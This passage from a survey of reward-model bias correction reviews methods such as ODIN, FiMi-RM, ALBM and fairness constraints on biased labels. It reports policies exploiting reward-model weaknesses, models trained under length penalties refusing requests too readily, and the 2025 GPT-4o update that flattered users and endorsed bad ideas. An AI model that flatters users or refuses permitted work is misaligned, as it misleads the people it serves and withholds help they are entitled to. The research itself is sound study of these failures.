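−½ [log P(m) + log P(−m)]

where P is the logistic function. The penalty is smallest, at about 0.69, when the gap is zero, and rises to 1.13 when one version leads by two points. Training therefore pushes the scores of the two versions together. The random labels are harmless here because neither answer deserves to win.

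Moya and colleagues build on earlier work on this method by asking which ties a team should add. Training on a tie has no effect if the policy already scores both options equally. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the best way to select ties from the scores alone is to take those with the largest score gaps. In their experiments, including some with language models, selected ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

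Random labels counteract the effect of the bias in the original pairs but do not remove the bias. *Style-Debiased DPO* instead adds pairs whose labels are biased in the opposite direction, by an amount calculated to cancel the original bias. According to the paper, this depends on an assumption that tie training does not need, and cancelling the average bias does not prevent leakage when style and facts are correlated across pairs.

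Patterning keeps the existing pairs but changes how much each one counts in training. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset, then sampled many slightly altered versions of the model that still fitted the data well. A pair's susceptibility measures how performance on that pair varies with performance on RM-Bench's Hard split across these versions. If the versions that did better on the pair also tended to do better on the Hard split, giving the pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy.

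The researchers calculated weights for the training pairs that should make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, then retrained it from the start. The weights averaged about 1. About 5% were negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Pairs with a much longer chosen response tended to get lower weights, but the correlation was only −0.23. A simpler scheme based on length alone overcorrected, leaving Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more.

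Patterning raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0. On chat questions, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% and Easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5%, which almost closed the gap between them. On coding questions, the gap stayed at 44 points. On harmless requests that a model should answer, accuracy on the Normal split fell by 16.8 points, which style can't explain. The researchers traced much of the damage to training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal.

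The researchers designed the correction to target RM-Bench and also tested it there, so the 14-point gain partly reflects that targeting. RewardBench 2 is a better check, although they also consulted it when choosing their settings, and accuracy on it fell by 1.4 points. A version with separate targets for each subject gained 10.2 points on RM-Bench's Hard subset and lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2.

### Rubrics with constrained signs

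In a rubric-based reward model, each response gets a rating for each quality on a list, and its score is a weighted sum of the ratings. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted the weights to preferences from Google's Gemma, which judged responses using Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward model would have encouraged it.

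A bias is easier to find in a rubric than in a neural network's activations because in a rubric it has a name and a number. After increasing the penalty on sycophancy, the researchers repeated a test in which users say they like or dislike the same piece of writing. The gap between the model's two ratings shrank substantially.

They also fitted a version in which desirable qualities could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights, leaving two items about political arguments unconstrained. The results were similar. If sycophancy is the only quality whose fitted weight has the wrong sign, this constraint will set its weight to zero. The model will then neither reward nor penalise sycophancy, and a team that wants a penalty must choose its size.

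Someone also has to decide which qualities are undesirable, so the constraint can reflect a value judgment as well as correct an error. Bias can still enter through other rubric items. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which criteria that rewarded including something made up 90.2% of a rubric's weight. Responses that met more of these criteria tended to be longer, and policies trained on the rubric wrote longer answers.

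### What the corrections cost

The table compares the main methods with the models they started from. Policy results are length-controlled win rates unless otherwise noted. They are not comparable between rows because the opponents differ.

| Method | Model and data | Ordinary accuracy | Bias-controlled test | Effect on policy or selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, re-run by Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, HH-RLHF | 70.1% → 70.1% | Shorter response chosen: 56.9% → 59.5% | DPO: 58.6% → 58.9% |
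| Post-hoc calibration | 33 reward models, RewardBench | +3.1 points, with length penalty | Length correlation: 0.29 → 0.02 | DPO: about +9.5 points (Llama 3 8B), +7 (Gemma 2 9B) |
| FiMi-RM | Qwen2.5 7B, HH-RLHF | 70.1% → 69.8% | Shorter response chosen: 56.9% → 65.7% | DPO: 58.6% → 62.2% |
| Linear probe for length | Five reward models, GSM8K | RewardBench 2: 70.1% → 69.3% | Padded correct answers, four newer models: 65.6% → 75.7% | Best-of-64 maths accuracy: 62.1% → 62.8% |
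| SteerRM | Six Llama 3.1 8B reward models, 500 synthetic pairs | RM-Bench average: 69.5% → 69.9% | RM-Bench Hard: 46.2% → 53.5% | – |
| Matched pairs | OpenLLaMA 3B, RLHFlow | RewardBench: 48.6% → 50.6% | Much shorter response preferred: 24.9% → 49.3% | Reinforcement learning: 19.0% → 37.2% |
| Patterning | Gemma 2 9B, Skywork | RewardBench 2: 77.4% → 76.0% | RM-Bench Hard: 42.4% → 56.6% | – |

FiMi-RM, the linear probe and Patterning all lost ordinary accuracy while improving on the controlled test. Zhao and colleagues deny that this drop means FiMi-RM got worse at judging quality. They point out that a model that always picked the longer response would score 100% on the pairs where annotators preferred the longer one, without understanding anything. They argue that FiMi-RM lost accuracy on those pairs because it had stopped using length as a shortcut.

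The fall in accuracy is weak evidence because it amounts to about 20 of 5,000 test pairs, which chance could easily produce. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 9B, overall accuracy rose from 66.4% to 67.3%. The trained policy is better evidence. Its answers were about a third shorter with labels from FiMi-RM than with labels from the ordinary reward model, yet GPT-4 preferred them more often, with a win rate of 67.3% against 61.7% even without adjusting for length. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so its bias should have worked against this result.

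Zhao and colleagues do not settle whether the correlation between length and quality should be zero, since people often want detail. A policy's average win rate could rise even if the correction worsened its answers to the minority of prompts that need long ones.

Post-hoc calibration also raised ordinary accuracy on RewardBench, so where the calibrated and original models disagreed, the labels must mostly have matched the calibrated ones. FiMi-RM's correction is more likely to lower measured accuracy on HH-RLHF, because the annotators' choices there have the same bias that it removes.

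The matched-pair results are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method reduces length bias without harming general performance, but a reward model that scores near chance has little accuracy to lose. The policy trained with their method wrote answers about half as long as before, and its win rate without the length adjustment rose only from 28.5% to 32.6%. Much of the improvement may have come from no longer rewarding padding. ODIN made answers slightly shorter than that in the same experiment, but its win rate fell to 11.3%, so shorter answers alone cannot explain the gain.

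## When the removed feature carried real information

A longer answer to a question about renewing a passport may list the documents to bring, warn that the photo must be recent and explain what to do if the old passport is missing. An annotator has good reason to prefer that answer to a two-line one. A reward model that stops rewarding length loses a rough but useful sign that an answer includes such details.

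Length also correlates with other features. Lamparth and colleagues cite research showing that language models can write more when they are unsure, because they add qualifications. They also analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. However, when the models gave only a verdict in a separate query, it was not reliably correlated with the length of the full response. Penalising length could make a policy hedge less or agree more, as well as leave out useful steps.

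### Prompts that call for longer answers

Bu, Huo and colleagues argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) that the right length for a response depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants more words than someone who asks what makes garlic taste spicy. A correction that weakens the reward for length equally on both prompts will improve the answer about garlic but make the explanation for a five-year-old worse.

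The study trained reward models from Vicuna 7B on WebGPT, a dataset of comparisons between answers to questions. It tested two existing corrections, length-balanced training data and ODIN, along with its own method, ALBM. It split the test pairs into a length-sensitive group and a length-neutral group.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Errors on length-sensitive pairs |
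|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Both existing corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs. Bu and colleagues call this overcorrection, but they sorted the pairs by whether annotators had chosen the longer or the shorter answer, not by reading the prompts. So, as with FiMi-RM, more errors where annotators chose the longer answer do not by themselves show that the corrections removed useful information.

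The trained policies are better evidence. GPT-4o compared each one with the policy trained on the ordinary reward model:

| Reward model | Answer length | Wins and losses, all prompts | Length-sensitive | Length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-balanced data | 52% shorter | 25% won, 45% lost | 20% won, 56% lost | 30% won, 34% lost |
| ODIN | 21% shorter | 28% won, 31% lost | 26% won, 40% lost | 30% won, 22% lost |
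| ALBM | 13% shorter | 37% won, 28% lost | 40% won, 30% lost | 34% won, 26% lost |

ODIN's policy lost on length-sensitive prompts and won on length-neutral ones. If GPT-4o were just biased toward longer answers, it should have scored the policy lower on both. This suggests that ODIN removed something useful for some prompts and something harmful for others.

ALBM scores quality and length separately, as ODIN does, but keeps the length score. An extra output layer reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

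total score = quality score + w × length score

Suppose one answer scores one point higher than another on length. If w is 0.9 for a request for an explanation and 0.1 for a quick factual question, that lead is worth 0.9 points in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The aim is for the policy to gain from length only where the prompt layer allows it.

The prompt layer learns from the annotators' choices, so it can also learn their mistakes. When Bu and colleagues tested ALBM on Reddit questions about academia, cooking, baking and the law, it relied more on length in the categories where people's ratings were more closely linked to length. That is appropriate if readers of legal advice need more detail, but not if they vote for long answers because these look thorough. The favourable reading is more likely on WebGPT, because GPT-4o preferred the ALBM policy's answers even though they were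 shorter than the ordinary policy's.

### Requests for a particular length

Some users say how long an answer should be. If a reward model has learned to ignore length, its score cannot reflect whether a response obeys "150 words or less". The same is true of a model that just scores longer responses higher. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, tested ordinary reward models on pairs of suitable answers of which only one kept to a stated limit. The models scored that answer higher about half the time, no better than guessing.

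The same models made little use of prompts in general. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt", the models matched the annotators' choices on 58–65% of pairs, compared with 56–64% with the real prompts.

The proposed remedy, the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model, compares the scores of one response y under two prompts, x and x′, where x′ is x with a length limit added. Ordinary training compares two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, but d is now r(x, y) − r(x′, y), the difference between the two scores.

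Suppose the annotators' chosen answer has 180 words. If "in 100 words or less" is added to the prompt, the answer breaks the limit, so the original prompt is labelled the better match. If the same limit is added to the prompt for a rejected answer of 80 words, the answer meets it, so the prompt with the limit is labelled the better match. Both sides of each comparison contain the same response, so a general bias toward long responses doesn't help the model predict the label. The model has to compare the response's length with the limit in the prompt.

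Both kinds of comparison are necessary. A reward model trained only on comparisons built from chosen answers gave lower scores to prompts with a limit, even when the response obeyed it.

In Cai and colleagues' test set, the chosen answer was the longer one in 59.78% of pairs. To test whether the models judged meaning, they had GPT-4o rewrite each pair twice, once so that the better answer was the shorter one and once so that it was the longer one. On the rewritten pairs, six ordinary reward models scored 54–61%, ODIN 56–68% and the new method 70–73%. In reinforcement learning with a reward model built from Qwen2.5 7B, using the new method instead of ordinary scores made the policy's answers less than half as long and raised its win rate from 40.3% to 49.3%.

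The rewritten pairs can't reveal an overcorrection, though. Rewriting changes the length but keeps the meaning, so length carries no information in this test, and a model that had lost a useful link between length and detail would score no worse. The method also deals with requests that users state, but the person renewing a passport will probably not write "in 200 words or more".

### What can happen to the policy

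The policy trained on length-balanced data may have lost to the ordinary one because it left out details that users wanted. It may also have learned to exploit another weakness in the reward model, such as a tendency to score confident answers too highly. Lamparth and colleagues treat these as different outcomes. They compare a policy trained on the original scores with one trained on the corrected scores, and check whether true reward changed and whether any unwanted feature changed besides the one the team was correcting.

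| True reward | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Displaced bias, neutral |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Displaced bias, harmful |

The paper calls displaced bias "reward bias substitution" and adds a label for corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to estimate them. For example, two teams may subtract different amounts for length if one measures its effect on human labels and the other on AI labels, and their policies may end up in different cells of the table.

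They trace overcorrection to two origins. The correction may be too strong, or it may have the wrong target, because the feature carried real information. To distinguish them, Lamparth and colleagues propose repeating the training with a fraction c of the correction:

corrected score = original score − c × (estimated effect of the feature)

If some value of c between 0 and 1 gives a better policy than no correction, the full correction was too strong and the team can reduce it. If every value makes the policy worse, the team concludes that the correction had the wrong target.

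The two origins overlap more than this suggests. Suppose 300-word answers serve users best. The policy writes 500 words with no correction, 300 at half strength, and 100 at full strength. The test classifies the correction as too strong, but length also carried real information, since 300 words served users better than 100.

A correction can fail at every strength even when length has no value of its own. In one of the paper's mathematical examples, the starting policy's longer responses tend to be better, so rewarding length indirectly raises quality, and any reduction in that reward lowers quality. The test is therefore a better guide to whether a weaker correction would help than to why the full one failed.

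### A length penalty that lowered factual accuracy

To see whether a bias can move during ordinary training, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning on scores from a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in a response. At λ = 8, a 200-token response has to earn 2.4 points more than a 170-token one to come out level. They ran the training four times at each of three settings and averaged the results:

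| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

On TriviaQA, where the model had to produce each answer itself and state the probability that it was right, the policy with the strongest penalty was wrong more often and slightly more confident. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were correct. An evaluator who checked only length and MMLU, a multiple-choice test, would have called the penalty a success.

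The researchers call this harmful displaced bias. Reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, and hedging adds words, so the reward for confidence and the pressure to be brief both discourage hedging. The researchers did not directly test whether the reward for confidence caused the change. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 points of that increase came from lower accuracy and only four from higher confidence. A change in tone does not obviously explain the lower accuracy, so the penalty may have damaged the policy in some other way.

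There was also little length bias to correct. Without a penalty, training lengthened responses only from 192 to 204 tokens, and the strongest penalty made them much shorter than they were before training. The experiment therefore tests strong pressure to be brief more than the removal of a bias. The milder penalty returned responses to about their original length, and the drop in TriviaQA accuracy with that penalty could be due to chance.

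The four runs with the strongest penalty also varied a lot, with a 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy from 0.29 to 0.52. All twelve runs used one small policy model, one reward model and one set of prompts. In an earlier experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the same kind of penalty on three other models ended with policies that refused requests too readily. If bias does move, where it moves may differ between models.

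### Two published corrections under selection

The same paper used five reward models to re-test two corrections from the previous section. One subtracts the typical score for each length, as Huang and colleagues proposed, and the other removes a length direction from the model's activations. Each reward model chose the best of 64 responses that Llama 3.2 1B had written to the same prompt.

Subtracting the curve slightly raised the average size of the correlation between score and length among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, from 0.103 to 0.116. Best-of-64 selection compares only responses to the same prompt. The subtraction appeared to work very well because the average fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to all prompts were pooled.

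Suppose recipes average 400 words and score 3 points, while answers to factual questions average 50 words and score 1. Length and score are then strongly linked across the collection, even if length doesn't affect the reward model's scores among recipes. A straight line through these two averages rises by 2 points over 350 words. After the team subtracts that trend from the scores, a 400-word recipe scores about 0.6 points less than an equally good 300-word one. The correction removes the link across prompts but introduces a bias against longer answers to the same prompt.

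| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, before → after subtracting the curve | Win rate after subtracting the curve | Win rate after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

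The win rates compare responses selected with corrected scores against those selected with the original scores, adjusted for length. Subtracting the curve made selection significantly worse for two reward models and better for two. On GSM8K maths problems, it left all five models favouring longer responses to the same prompt, and accuracy with AllenAI's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the direction worked better, failing only for AllenAI's model, which already had a slight bias against longer responses on AlpacaEval.

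The curve has small effects on win rates, and the researchers used it at its default strength without tuning. Three of them had also helped develop the method that performed better. They did not measure other unwanted features, so they can't say whether the failures were overcorrections or displaced biases. They also did not try partial strengths, which might have shown whether a weaker correction would have helped.

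### Why a fixed test set cannot separate the outcomes

A bigger or better-labelled test set might not have predicted these failures. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed set of responses cannot distinguish success from overcorrection, and their theorem also covers success with side effects and displaced bias. The outcome depends on the policy the team trains.

In their proof, each response has a length, a confidence and a quality, each with mean zero and variance one. True reward is quality alone. The flawed reward is length + confidence + quality, and the correction subtracts length, leaving confidence + quality. The three features are uncorrelated in the test set. All of this is the same in every case, so every possible test score is too, including any comparison with true reward.

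Only the starting policy differs. Let r be the correlation between length and quality in its responses, and s the correlation between length and confidence. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, which shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. The average quality after training is therefore

- with the original reward: (r + 0 + 1) / β
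- with the corrected reward: (0 + 1) / β

The correction changes average quality by −r/β and, by the same calculation, average confidence by −s/β. With β = 1, the four starting policies give these results:

| Length–confidence correlation (s) | Length–quality correlation (r) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
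| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Displaced bias, harmful |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

If a policy pads answers that have little content, r is negative, and removing the reward for length improves quality. If it writes longer answers when there is more content to convey, r is positive, and the same correction lowers quality. The team can't tell from the test set which kind of policy it is about to train, because the responses in the test set don't come from that policy.

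Confidence falls in the two middle rows, though a team might welcome that if a flawed reward has made the policy overconfident. The classification counts any change in another unwanted feature, in either direction. Changing s from 0.5 to −0.5 would make confidence rise instead, and the proof would still hold.

There is an exception when the test responses come from the starting policy and the team knows β. The team can then estimate what the trained policy would write by giving each test response a weight of e^(score/β). At β = 0.1, however, a response that scores one point higher than another gets about 22,000 times as much weight, so a few responses may determine the estimate.

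The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a fixed test can still be informative. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and a policy on each. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the policies' results was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. In another experiment, the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench, out of four, produced the weakest policy, though the policies' average results differed by only 1.2 points and each came from a single run.

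### What would be enough to separate them

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an evaluator can identify the outcome from responses written by the two trained policies. The evaluator needs each policy's average true reward and its average for every unwanted feature other than the target. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by changes in exactly these averages.

By this standard, none of the 30 published works on bias correction they surveyed has shown a clean success. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the re-test above. Bu and colleagues' paper is among the five because of the results for the existing corrections. Another 12 reported that the policy improved but did not track a stated list of other unwanted features. The other 13 did not measure the effect on the policy's true reward. Many of these corrections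 may have worked, but the evidence to show it is missing.

The standard is harder to meet than the theorem suggests, because it requires someone to measure true reward on the new responses. Developers build reward models because true reward is hard to measure. Lamparth and colleagues used accuracy on trivia questions, which have an answer key, but emotional support has none. Averages can also hide changes. If half of a policy's answers become much more confident and the other half much less, average confidence can stay the same.

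The evaluator must also name the unwanted features in advance. A shift towards an unlisted feature goes unnoticed, so a team can claim only that no bias moved to the features it measured. Features that carry some real information are a further problem, because the paper's definitions class them as relevant and exclude any shift towards them. Stated confidence may be such a feature, since one of the Skywork reward models in the previous section became worse at recognising correct answers when researchers removed its preference for confident ones. If a team treats confidence as useful information, the length-penalty experiment becomes a case of overcorrection, even though the measurements, including the fall in accuracy, are the same.

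## What happens to the cost when cleaner labels are available

A few datasets have two labels for every case, a flawed one and a better one. An evaluator can train a model on the flawed labels, apply a correction and score the result against both sets of labels. Most of these datasets come from research on fairness in decisions about people, where the suspect feature is sex or race instead of length or flattery. The models output yes or no instead of a score, but they learn bias from their labels just as reward models do.

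### Guessed grades and real exam results

Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, started with records of school students' free time, study habits and exam grades. They showed participants limited information about each student and asked them to predict the grade. They expected participants to underrate boys because of stereotypes that boys are lazier and less mature, and a pilot study found this bias. Each student has both a participant's guess and a real pass or fail result. They treat the real result as the fair label because every student had a chance to show what they could do. Hiring records contain no such label because rejected applicants never get that chance.

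*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared fairness methods using the data on 856 of these students. Some methods change the training data, some add a penalty for treating groups differently, and one sets a separate pass mark for each group. The researchers trained every model on the guesses and applied each method at several strengths, with sex and parents' education as the protected features. As the predictions became fairer, their accuracy fell when measured against held-out guesses but rose when measured against the exam results.

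The ranking of the methods also changed, so a team that had only the guesses would have picked the wrong one. The methods that gave up the least accuracy for fairness when scored against the guesses did worse when scored against the exam results, probably because they left more of the participants' bias in place.

The sample is small, with 856 students. An accuracy of 75% measured on all of them would be uncertain by about three percentage points either way. Each test used only some of the students, although the researchers averaged over five random splits. They plot the results without stating the size of the gains, and they say that datasets with two labels are rare and often small. They also expect some bias to remain in the exam results.

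### Adding bias to correct labels

Earlier researchers had no such dataset and simulated the bias. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) used synthetic data and the COMPAS records, which show whether criminal defendants in a Florida county reoffended within two years. They treated the COMPAS records as correct and created a second, biased set of labels from them. One of their fairness methods penalises the squared difference between two groups' average predicted chance of a positive label.

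The fairer classifiers sometimes scored lower than an ordinary classifier on the biased labels, but they scored higher on the correct labels, where their lead grew as the researchers added more bias.

These results assume that the correct labels have the same share of positives in both groups. The shares differ in the COMPAS records, so the researchers removed test cases until they matched. Without this step, the fairness methods lowered accuracy on the correct labels when there was little label bias and raised it when there was a lot. Forcing equal rates on groups that really differ adds some error, so it improves accuracy only if it removes more error than it adds.

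Wick and colleagues anticipate the objection that their argument is circular, because it assumes that the truth is fair and then finds that fairness brings a model closer to the truth. They reply that a classifier that guesses at random is also fair, so fairness alone does not guarantee accuracy. The reviewers at NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper in 2019, accepted it for its ideas but found its experiments weak.

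### Which constraint suits which error

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) worked out when training on flawed labels with a fairness constraint produces the classifier that is best on correct labels. In their setting, the data is accurate for group A and biased against group B. The best classifier accepts the same share of both groups and makes errors at the same rate in both.

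Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 job applicants, 500 of them qualified, and the applications make clear which ones are qualified. A biased committee labels group A correctly but marks 300 of the 500 qualified applicants in group B as unqualified.

| Classifier | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the qualified people in A and nobody in B | 90% | 75% |
| Accepts every qualified person | 85% | 100% |

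Ordinary training picks the first classifier. Equal opportunity, a common fairness constraint, requires the model to accept the same share of each group's positive cases, here the people labelled qualified. The first classifier fails because it accepts all of these people in group A and none in group B. The second accepts all of them in both groups, so it passes. A classifier that rejected everyone in group B could pass only by rejecting everyone in group A too, which would add 500 errors. Training with the constraint therefore picks the second classifier, which lowers measured accuracy by five points and raises true accuracy by 25 points.

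Equalized odds is stricter because it also requires the model to accept the same share of the people labelled unqualified in each group. The second classifier accepts none of these people in group A, but in group B it accepts the 300 out of 800 whom the committee had mislabelled. Equalized odds therefore rules out this classifier, even though it is right about everyone.

Demographic parity ignores the labels and requires the model to accept the same share of each group. It fails when the bias affects who is in the data. Suppose the committee labels everyone correctly, but 250 qualified people in group B are missing from the dataset. The correct classifier accepts half of group A (500 of 1,000) and one third of group B (250 of 750). To satisfy demographic parity, it would have to accept unqualified people in B or reject qualified people in A.

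The table shows whether the correct classifier passes each constraint on the biased data in these two examples.

| Constraint | Qualified people mislabelled | Qualified people missing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Passes | Passes |
| Equalized odds | Fails | Passes |
| Demographic parity | Passes | Fails |

Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity has similar problems when qualified people are mislabelled, but the failure they work through involves people missing from the data. In the mislabelling example, the correct classifier accepts half of each group regardless of the committee's labels, so it satisfies demographic parity. This fits the simulations by Wick and colleagues, in which a demographic parity penalty improved accuracy on the correct labels.

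In another of their experiments, they left positive cases from the protected group out of the training data. Two methods that enforced parity on that data overcompensated and became unfair to the other group, and their accuracy fell on both the biased and the correct labels. A third method enforced parity on a separate set of unlabelled cases from which nobody had been removed, and it stayed almost perfectly fair. Favier and colleagues later proved that after this kind of selection even the correct model generally shows a gap between the groups on the biased sample, so a team that pushes the gap to zero will move away from the correct model.

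Equal opportunity also has limits. The proof assumes unlimited data, and group A has to be large enough to outweigh the errors in group B. If B makes up no more than a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than 25% of the time, the constraint works for any amount of mislabelling or missing data short of total. Outside the limits that Blum and Stangl derive, training with the constraint can produce a classifier that rejects everyone or accepts everyone.

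A simpler remedy is to give group B's positive cases more weight until their share matches group A's. This works when the data has only one of the two faults but can fail when it has both. Suppose group B has 200 qualified and 600 unqualified people. If 400 of the unqualified are missing from the data and the committee mislabels 100 of the qualified, the dataset has 400 people, 100 of them labelled qualified, which matches the true share of 25%. Reweighting then changes nothing, although half of the qualified people have the wrong label.

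### Errors that run in both directions

Equal opportunity works in the committee example because the committee never marks an unqualified person as qualified, so every positive label left in group B is right. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) studies what happens without this condition.

Suppose a careless committee flips 30% of group B's labels at random, so that 350 qualified and 150 unqualified people are labeled qualified. The correct classifier accepts only 70% of the people labeled qualified in group B, compared with 100% in group A, so it violates equal opportunity. Wang and colleagues prove that if the groups are otherwise identical, the constraint leads to a classifier that accepts unqualified people as often as qualified ones. A model that can treat the groups differently can also satisfy the constraint by rejecting 30% of the qualified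 people in group A, whose labels were correct.

One experiment used the Adult dataset, which records whether people in a US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers flipped 30% of the women's labels and left the men's unchanged, then trained one classifier without a constraint and one with an equal opportunity constraint.

| Measure | Women, no constraint | Women, constraint | Men, no constraint | Men, constraint |
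|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| Negative cases wrongly marked positive | 53.4% | 78.1% | 46.8% | 84.3% |

The constraint made predictions worse for both groups, and more so for the men. Label errors can also hide the real gap between the groups. Suppose a classifier accepts 60% of qualified and 40% of unqualified people in group A, and 75% and 25% in group B. Measured against the careless committee's labels, group B's rates also come out as 60% and 40%. The classifier then appears to satisfy equalized odds, although a qualified person in group A is 15 percentage points less likely to be accepted than one in group B. Wang and colleagues propose estimating each group's label error rates and using them to correct both the training penalty and the fairness constraint.

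A team that watches a fairness measure instead of accuracy can therefore be misled in the same way. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, found this with 1,471 tweets that about ten crowd workers each had marked as offensive or not. For every tweet, they trained on the label from the worker who was most biased against African American English. Their better labels were majority votes by workers who had been told to consider context.

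As the model received more training data, the difference in accuracy between tweets in African American English and other tweets shrank towards zero when measured on the biased labels, but grew when measured on the better labels. The biased labels also wrongly showed lower accuracy on the other tweets, so a team that collected more data on the lower-scoring group would have helped the group for which the model was already more accurate. The researchers deliberately chose the most biased worker, so most real datasets should be less extreme. The better labels are crowd workers' opinions and may be biased too.

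Teams can also try to repair the labels. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, added group-dependent errors to ordinary datasets, ran six repair methods, and tested the resulting models on both the flawed and the original labels. One method, which relabels a case only when two very different models agree, improved both fairness and predictive performance on the original labels. Another, based on clusters of similar cases, reduced discrimination the most but predicted worse on both sets of labels. Its worse performance on the original labels indicates that it overcorrected.

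The method that correctly restored the most labels produced a model hardly better than one trained on the flawed data. It may have fixed many labels that had little effect on the model, or missed the ones that had more.

Repairing the test labels with the same method used on the training labels made the models' predictions look better than they did on the original labels for three of the six methods. If a method makes the same mistakes in the training and test data, the model gets credit for repeating them. Cleaner test labels are therefore much more useful when they come from a different source.

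Legast, Fouss and Calders added controlled amounts of label bias and selection bias to real datasets that originally had little discrimination. They found that how well a correction works depends on the type of bias and on other characteristics of the dataset. Theory can rule out some corrections, but a team still has to test the rest on its own data.

### Health spending and health need

The best-known real case involves an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, and the patients with the highest predictions got the extra care. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* that, at the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The US health system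 had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were even though it predicted costs well.

Li and colleagues call this a construct gap. The cost records may be accurate, but they measure something other than health, so checking them for mistakes would not have revealed the problem.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same patients, using different labels. For each model, they calculated what share of all patients' costs and chronic conditions the highest-ranked 3% of patients accounted for.

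| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The second model is clearly worse when judged by costs but clearly better when judged by illness, and it nearly doubles the share of Black patients among those selected. The researchers changed only what the model predicted and imposed no fairness constraint.

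The paper's most quoted figure, a rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different calculation. The researchers took the original program's selection and replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until those at the cut-off were equally ill. The figure shows how unequal the original selection was, not what a retrained model achieved.

The better label, a count of recorded conditions, could still understate the needs of people with poor access to care, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The choice of label also depends on the purpose. If a hospital wanted only to forecast its spending, cost would be the true target and the second model would actually be worse.

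### Flattering answers and their effects

For a chatbot, the flawed label is often a user's immediate reaction. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

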